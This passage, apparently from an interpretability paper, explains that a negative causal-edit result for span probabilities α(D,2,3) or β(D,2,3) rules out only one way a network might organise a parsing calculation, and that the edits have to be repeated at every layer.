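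Even a reliable negative result for α(D,2,3) or β(D,2,3) would rule out only one way of organising the calculation. The network might use another method, such as the shortcut that Doshi and colleagues describe for fixed trees or the phrases with holes of Jerad and colleagues. It might then never compute β(D,2,3) as a separate number, but its predictions would still depend on the odds of the two groupings. Researchers would therefore need a separate table of expected effects for each method. They would also have to repeat the edits at every layer, because changing a quantity after the network has used it does not affect the prediction.
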